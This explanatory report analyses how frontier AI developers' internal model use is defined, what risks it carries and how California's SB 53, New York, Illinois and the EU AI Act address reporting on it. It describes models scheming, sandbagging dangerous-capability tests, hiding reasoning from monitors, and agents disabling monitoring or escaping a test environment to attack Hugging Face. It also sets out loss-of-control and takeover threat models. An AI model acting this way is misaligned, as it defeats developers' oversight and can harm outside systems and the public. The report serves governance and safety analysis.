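# Reporting the risks of AI models that developers use internally

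## What is internal use of an AI model, and what are its risks?

Internal use of an AI model means use by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not people outside the company can use the model too. Many writers call it internal deployment. It matters most at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to outside users, and they never release some models.

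Rules in California, New York and the European Union are relevant to that period. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) interpret them as calling for internal-use risk reports, in which a developer assesses the risks of its own use of models and describes its safeguards. What a report should cover depends on how the developer uses models internally and what could go wrong when it does.

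### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and code. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for passing tests. Before giving customers access, developers usually also train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. But a developer can use the model internally before adding these safeguards, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer mostly from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

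Much of the work that matters for risk is building other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research and engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the underlying infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, during the later stages of that model's own development.

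An employee may ask a model a question, give it part of a project and use the result, or leave a whole project to it as a kind of virtual worker. Stix and colleagues expected virtual workers to need broad permissions to read and write the company's code, merge changes into the shared codebase and run experiments on the company's computing clusters. In April 2025 they said they had no public evidence of which permissions models actually held. Developers have since disclosed a little more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a short section on internal deployment and a test that forecasts misbehaviour by simulating OpenAI staff's Codex traffic.

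OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues give three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long outside testers had the model, so staff may well have had it for longer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some models are never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

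### Three definitions

Writers on the subject draw the boundary of internal use in different places, and the choice decides which models a report would cover.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Their definition draws on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues distinguish use by a system's developer from deployment to the public or to private customers. In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues write, "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." The problem with requiring exclusivity is that a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even if the developer still uses it to write training code as before.

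Charnock and colleagues use a different definition for this reason. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer, whether or not it has been released. These are tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. But their definition excludes an unreleased model that only drafts contracts for the legal team, however capable it is, even though an employee could misuse it for other tasks.

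Delaney and colleagues use the term for all unreleased models, and for internal versions of released models that have greater capabilities, expanded access or weaker filters. The scope of this definition depends largely on what "expanded access" means. If it includes a coding model's ability to read the developer's training code, the definition covers nearly every privileged task. On a narrower reading, a developer could use the public version of a model for sensitive work without having to report it.

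| Case | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks | Unreleased, or less restricted than the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model drafts contracts | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The public version of a model writes training code | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if its access counts as expanded |
| Staff draft contracts with an unfiltered version of a released model | Covered if the version counts as a separate system | Not covered | Covered |

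The broadest sense of "internal use", any use by the developer, covers every row in the table. It also covers much harmless office work, so a reporting rule based on it would still have to specify which uses need detailed reporting.

### How internal use could do harm

Delaney and colleagues divide the risks by their source. A model may take harmful actions that nobody requested, or an employee or contractor may abuse their access.

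The model itself may pose a risk if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues different goals from those its developers intended. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers can accidentally reward the wrong behaviour through a badly designed training task, or a model can behave well in training but not in situations that training didn't cover. A misaligned model might also scheme, that is, pursue its goals covertly and strategically while appearing to cooperate. For example, it might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid stricter safeguards.

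The argument that very capable models would tend towards scheming is more speculative. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more computing power and without interruption, so systems with different goals could all gain from acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and hiding that they were doing so. By April 2025 researchers had seen only incompetent versions of this behaviour, in controlled settings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes a later attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. The attack is stronger evidence for the general worry about internal use, because the models did damage outside the company before they were released, but it does not by itself establish scheming.

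According to Delaney and colleagues, AI models worsen the old problem of insider threats in two ways. A model is a powerful tool for someone who already means harm, and it is also a valuable thing to steal or tamper with. Stix and colleagues leave insider threats outside their main analysis but briefly give some examples. An employee who could edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, might tell it to always act in that employee's interest. An employee might also alter the training data so that successive generations of models keep a hidden loyalty.

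Whoever acts, the harm could take the form of sabotage, catastrophic misuse or theft:

- Sabotage of AI research includes poisoning the data for the next model, corrupting the code that trains it or rigging the tests that it must pass. The effects could compound over time, and developers may find them difficult to detect.
- Catastrophic misuse means that people inside the company turn a model to the development of biological weapons, large cyberattacks or something of similar scale.
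- Theft concerns the weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Whoever holds a copy can train away its safety measures and run it without the developer's monitoring. The thief could be a person, or the model copying itself.

Stix and colleagues explore two scenarios in more detail. In the first, loss of control, a developer uses models for AI research, they help build a better model, that model takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats while people review a shrinking share of the work. Progress could then outpace the public trends that governments now extrapolate from, and nobody outside the developer would see it accelerate because the models are unreleased. If a model in this loop is scheming, it may also gain more computing power and more influence over the design of its successor with each round. In the second scenario, which doesn't require a misbehaving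 model, a small group, perhaps only a company's leadership, has sole access to systems far ahead of everyone else's and uses them to accumulate power undetected, damaging democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

Delaney and colleagues don't list that second scenario separately among their three harms, so a report based on their scheme could miss it. Several of the other dangers appeared earlier in Chan's *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Charnock and colleagues credit Chan with warning about theft, sabotage, models that pursue unintended goals, and policymakers who lack the information to assess these dangers.

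### When is internal use riskier than release?

The most obvious difference between internal and external use is what the model can access. A coding model that goes wrong at a customer's office can damage the systems the customer gives it access to. Inside its developer, the same model may be able to reach the training infrastructure, the safety tests, the security controls and the weights of other models. Because customers do not have access to the training pipeline, sabotage of AI research is mainly a risk of internal use.

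Outsiders also see less of internal use. Much of what they learn about a developer's safety work comes from its safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and from its system cards, which describe each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may never have one. A safety case goes further than either document. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for shared norms under which developers would try to find flaws in such arguments before a model's first use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* (2026).

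Releasing a model brings public scrutiny as well as documents. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this scrutiny holds companies accountable, since they often make improvements once problems become visible, and that internal use does not expose problems in this way. There is some direct evidence that outside testing helps. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that the company could then fix.

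Staff also sometimes use a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. There can be good reason for this. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to test how far the model helps people with virology protocols, and a version that refused the questions would not have shown this. But if someone who wants to cause harm gets access to the helpful-only version, it is more dangerous than anything a customer can buy. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, and that developers have less reputational reason to accept that loss when only staff use the model. It is hard to tell how far developers have weakened safeguards for this reason. For GPT-6.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI described controls on internal use similar to those on external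 use.

Misuse by outsiders, by contrast, is a greater risk when a model is released. Release extends access from a limited group of staff to anyone with an account, so even if bad intentions are rare, some users will almost certainly have them. For this reason, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and wide access would have sped up attacks on them. Delaney and colleagues judge that the weights of an internal model are probably no easier for outside hackers to steal than those of a public one, and possibly harder.

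Withholding a model from release therefore removes only some of its risks. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### The gap between internal and released models

The boldest claim about the current gap between internal and released models appeared in an article by Mills on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen unnamed people told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their released ones. They said these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources also said the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

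Two dozen sources is a lot for a report of this kind, and neither company denies the substance in the reply Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The claim about hidden reasoning also has some support on the record, though for a released model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some cases, as thezvi notes from the system card.

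However, Mills gives no test results or measurements to support the claims about control and concealment. Her sources are people "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the two companies, and employees who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter than those who are not. The number of sources also doesn't show how common the alarm is among staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* (2026) noted that the article contains no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profit before safety. Later coverage, including IBTimes UK's, mostly retells the Axios story and should not count as confirmation. The report is good evidence that the dispute exists and fair evidence that the unreleased models are ahead, but it gives readers very little they can check about how far ahead the models are or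 how hard they are to control.

Some public evidence bears on the size of the lead. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a research version of Claude. Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki (2026) published a measure of OpenAI's pretraining progress, log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average, over a held-out text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to about 2.1.

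GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). The breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

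OpenAI's own figures show a gap, but they don't establish how large it is in practice. The measure covers only pretraining, and it differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do far more. Anthropic had published no comparable figure when Mowshowitz wrote, so the claim about its models rests on the unnamed sources and the Riemann proof.

Delaney and colleagues expect competition to widen the gap, because a developer that releases a model good at AI research also helps its rivals. OpenAI's latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a counterexample so far. OpenAI put it on sale even though it is the first model the company has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

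## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California requires the largest frontier developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, so its wording matters outside California too.

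### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and another 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, although neither stage would exceed the threshold alone.

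A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so keeping the model in-house doesn't exempt it from the law. But the main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold suits companies that sell access to their models, but a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research could stay below it, however capable those models were. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions.

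Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count either.

The definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, does include internal use. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that this will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

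- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks from information that is already public in a similar form and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

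Some dangers of internal use fit this definition well. For example, an employee might use a helpful-only model to develop a biological weapon, or a model might escape its developer's control and cause a billion dollars of damage. The definition fits badly if a scheming model poisons its successor's training data, because the harm might appear years later through many small failures, none of which passes the threshold. The same problem arises if a company's leaders gradually accumulate power with the help of unreleased systems. A developer can still assess these risks, but SB 53 probably doesn't require it to report them.

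### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Three of the ten topics that the framework must cover concern internal use:

- Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires it to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
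- Section 22757.12(a)(7) requires it to describe how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, interpreted these provisions as requiring a developer to explain, before it uses a model extensively, what assessments and safeguards it has and why it believes they are adequate. The statute is slightly weaker, because it requires only a description of the developer's approach to each topic and lets the developer decide what is adequate. It also doesn't define "extensively", so one company might decide that a model is in extensive use once a single research team relies on it every day, and another only once it is the default for all staff.

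The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

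Because internal use doesn't count as deployment, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model while only its own staff use it, and may never have to if it doesn't release the model. OpenAI, for example, would have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra only if it gave outsiders access for a purpose other than development or evaluation. The public can read how a developer intends to manage internal use in general, but has no right to a report on any particular unreleased model.

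### The confidential summary

Any required reporting on the risks of such a model goes instead to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing.

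SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to approve that schedule, and it sets no maximum interval. A developer could argue that a yearly summary is reasonable because the law requires only a yearly review of the framework. But such a summary could easily arrive after the weeks or months of internal use it was meant to cover.

The law also sets no minimum content for the summary of internal-use risk, which doesn't have to name the models, describe what staff use them for, or include test results. This is surprising, because the Legislature listed eleven items for a large developer's transparency report and four for a report of a critical safety incident. In its findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law doesn't standardise these summaries.

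Cal OES's public page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not list what the summaries should contain either. It directs developers to a secure portal for incident reports and periodic summaries, and repeats the statute's sentence on timing. The office could suggest a template, but it probably could not make one binding, because the only regulations that SB 53 expressly authorises it to adopt concern federal incident-reporting rules that can replace California's own.

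In a late compromise, California legislators took assessments of internal use out of the bill's public disclosure requirements and substituted the confidential summaries. A State Assembly committee analysis describes the changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

### Can a developer avoid reporting by not assessing?

The word "any" in section 22757.12(d) may create a loophole. Read by itself, the provision requires a developer to summarise whatever assessments it has made, so a developer that made none would have nothing to send.

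The framework duties narrow this loophole. Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and a framework stating that the developer makes no such assessments would hardly meet that requirement. The developer must also comply with its framework, so skipping an assessment it promised there is itself a violation. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which counts against treating the summary as optional.

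But developers write their own commitments. A company could commit to assessing internal-use risk only when a model crosses a capability threshold that the company has defined. If its tests put every model just below the threshold for a year, it would make no assessment, break no commitment and arguably owe no summary. A company that commits to assessing every new model before its first internal use would have something to report several times a year.

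So a large developer probably can't avoid assessing internal use, but it has wide control over how often and how thoroughly it does so. This gives developers some reason to promise less, because a more demanding framework creates more to report and more ways to break the law. The main pressure to promise more comes from publication, because outsiders can criticise a vague framework and a developer that weakens a strong one has to justify the change in public.

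### Confidentiality, false statements and penalties

The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Within Cal OES, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see them. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Officials have clearer instructions about incident reports than about internal-use summaries. Cal OES must review every incident report that developers submit, and either it or the Attorney General may share those reports with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. These provisions don't mention internal-use summaries, so Cal OES has no explicit duty to review them or explicit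 authority to share them, even with the Attorney General, who enforces the law. Cal OES might still conclude that the Attorney General's staff need to know what a summary says, and the Attorney General has his own investigative powers.

The rules on omissions also differ between published documents and confidential summaries. A developer can redact a published framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements apply only to published documents, so they don't oblige a developer to explain what it leaves out of a confidential summary or to keep the omitted material.

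The law's ban on false statements is the main protection against a misleading summary. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. These rules appear to cover the summaries, since the Legislature didn't limit them to public statements. A short summary would be lawful, but one that gave a false impression by leaving out a serious finding might not be. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

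A large frontier developer that violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum was $10 million before the Legislature amended the bill. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The bar on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to frontier developers below the threshold, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

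| Document | When a developer owes it | Does it cover models in internal use only? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, if it is a large frontier developer | Yes, as a general policy | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | No | The public, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months or on its own reasonable schedule, if it has made an assessment | Yes | Cal OES staff who need to know |
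| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes | Cal OES, and officials with whom the state shares it |

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient", though it acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments. This criticism is stronger for internal use than for released models, because most of what developers disclose about internal use goes to only one state office.

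### Submissions and enforcement so far

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the summaries work. Cal OES's page doesn't give the number of submissions or name the companies that made them. The annual reports due from 2027 may not help, since they cover only incidents.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI made that commitment in its framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for breaking it, but the group's allegation doesn't establish a violation.

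California has taken action over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

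Much of the conduct at issue took place before release. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that one of the two models OpenAI was testing was unreleased. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

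The lawsuit's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It is therefore not a straightforward test of the reporting duties, though SB 53 could still play a part, since California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

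One reason may be that SB 53's definitions fit the attack poorly. Two months earlier, Newsom had issued an executive order calling for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as this one (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Widening it would be unnecessary if the current definition clearly covered the attack.

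The complaint also mentions more than 80 cases, reported by OpenAI itself, in which agents escaped the company's control in tests. IBTimes UK stresses that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Because of the confidentiality rules, the public can't check whether any of these cases appeared in a summary to Cal OES. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the lawsuit.

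### How California could implement or change the law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, and in return developers disclose evidence that government bodies can verify.

They argue that California's early choices will influence how it manages AI risks for years, especially its choices about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

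The internal-use summary involves a good deal of trust and very little verification. Cal OES receives a developer's account of its own assessment, and SB 53 gives the agency no express right to demand the assessment itself. The level of detail in frameworks probably matters most here among the choices that Ziosi and her co-authors discuss, because the framework determines which assessments a developer must make and therefore what it must summarise. Their views may carry some weight in practice because one of them, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, part of the industry that the law regulates.

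Changes to SB 53 are also under discussion. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's executive order then called for recommendations on independently verifying the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.

The results came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and development, and transparency about automated AI research. Unlike the transparency report, testing during development would bring outside scrutiny to models that are still in internal use. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode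 in favour of the plan, adds that developers would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Unlike the current summary, that report would include at least one specified number.

None of this is law yet. Wiblin expects the legislature to return on 7 December 2026, and he notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force sooner by passing it in a special session or as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

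### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delaney and colleagues interpret the act, like SB 53, as calling for reports on the risks of internal use.

It is less clear whether Illinois's law, SB 315, requires internal-use reports. Ziosi and her co-authors count Illinois among the states with frameworks inspired by SB 53, but California's summary requirement is a single sentence, and another state could require published frameworks and incident reports without it. Delaney and colleagues don't list Illinois among the jurisdictions whose rules call for internal-use reports.

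For a developer that already reports to California, a second state's law would matter most if it specified what a summary must contain, set a fixed schedule or allowed more people to read the summary. If the second state copied California's wording, the developer could probably send it the same summary.

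## Does EU law cover models that are not released?

Unlike California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal use. It probably covers internal use of a model that the developer also releases in the EU, but lawyers disagree about models that never leave the company. Delaney and colleagues describe the Act's application to internal use as "less clear-cut" than that of the American laws. Pistillo's legal memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

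### How the Act attaches duties to a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and for AI systems, which combine a model with other components. Even adding a user interface turns a model into a system, according to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025). Most duties on systems apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and using a coding agent at an AI company normally isn't one. The duties on models therefore matter more for internal use.

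Under Article 2(1)(a), those duties fall on providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there by supplying it for "distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act also covers a system if its provider puts it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(a) applies the putting-into-service test to systems but not to models, and much of the legal dispute comes from this difference.

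A provider has further duties if its model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their use of computing power in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends and staff start using the model. But the provider only has to show that the model meets the threshold and doesn't have to say what staff will use it for.

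Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The systemic risks include those from the model's "development" and "use" as well as from placing it on the market. This wording fits internal use well, but the obligations apply only to a company that already counts as the provider of a model under the Act.

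### Arguments that the Act covers internal-only models

It is fairly easy to argue that the Act covers internal AI systems. A developer that gives a coding agent to staff in Dublin is supplying it "for own use in the Union". The developer is also a deployer, which the Act defines as anyone using a system under their authority, and Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU. If staff run the agent only in California but colleagues in Europe use its research results, Article 2(1)(c) might still apply. But all three provisions concern systems, so they don't by themselves impose Article 55's duties for the model inside the agent.

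Pistillo makes that connection through recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Developers often use frontier models internally in this way, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk has advised that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

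Recital 97 makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to any product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. A tool for booking meeting rooms would qualify. A model that helps to build the company's next product might not, since that work is arguably essential to the product. But the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accordingly limits the exception to models without systemic risk, which would exclude most frontier models.

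This is the best argument for coverage, but it depends heavily on a recital. Recitals can help a court interpret a law, but they can't override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle when he rejects a wide research exemption that recital 109 seems to suggest. An opponent could apply the same principle to recital 97 and argue that the recital adds a kind of market placement that Article 3 doesn't contain. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for a model that runs on American servers. If nobody in the EU uses the agent, the developer may never have put it into service there.

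Pistillo also considers a broader reading, under which a developer places a model on the market by using it internally, because it makes the model available for "use" in its own business. He cites the EU's deforestation regulation, under which commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business, and Commission guidelines from July 2025, which include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. But he acknowledges that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that and "putting into service". The Commission may also have meant its example to cover only internal processes that fall outside recital 97's exception.

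Another argument for covering internal general-purpose models is that if the Act covered internal systems but not the models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker, specialised tools and leave out its most capable ones. That would be strange, but it doesn't prove that legislators intended something else. Pistillo notes that this result might even be consistent with the Act's generally lighter rules for models.

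In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) likewise warns that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". The article starts from OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows why the question matters in practice, but it is a hard example for those who argue that EU law covers unreleased models, because a model built for research is the most likely to be exempt.

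### Arguments that it does not

The simplest argument against coverage is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service. Article 3(63) goes further by excluding models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model.

This exclusion is a serious problem for the argument from recital 97. If a model that staff use for AI research isn't legally a general-purpose model, it can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, so the word "always" in the recital doesn't help the argument. Pistillo would answer that once staff use the model in an agent, it is no longer at the stage "before" it is placed on the market. The disagreement is therefore about whether using the model in this way places it on the market, and we can't settle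 that from Article 3(63) or recital 97 without assuming the answer.

The exclusion is weakest when staff use a model for several purposes. Recital 97 restricts it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a model that staff also use to review contracts or monitor the company network for intruders has other purposes. In this case, opponents of coverage would have to argue that the article, which doesn't contain the word "sole", prevails over the recital.

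Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a provider specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that the whole company uses doesn't fit this description. Recital 25 adds that any other system used for research and development should remain subject to the Act.

The harder case is a model that a developer trains only to automate AI research. Pistillo argues that much of this work is product-oriented rather than scientific, a distinction he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented research. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while using an agent to make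 the company's chips more productive would be product-oriented.

The rules on chemicals are a loose guide to AI, as Pistillo recognises. Scale is a doubtful test of whether work is scientific research, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also difficult to apply, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. The EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer with a dedicated research model would therefore have a reasonable but not secure claim to the exemption.

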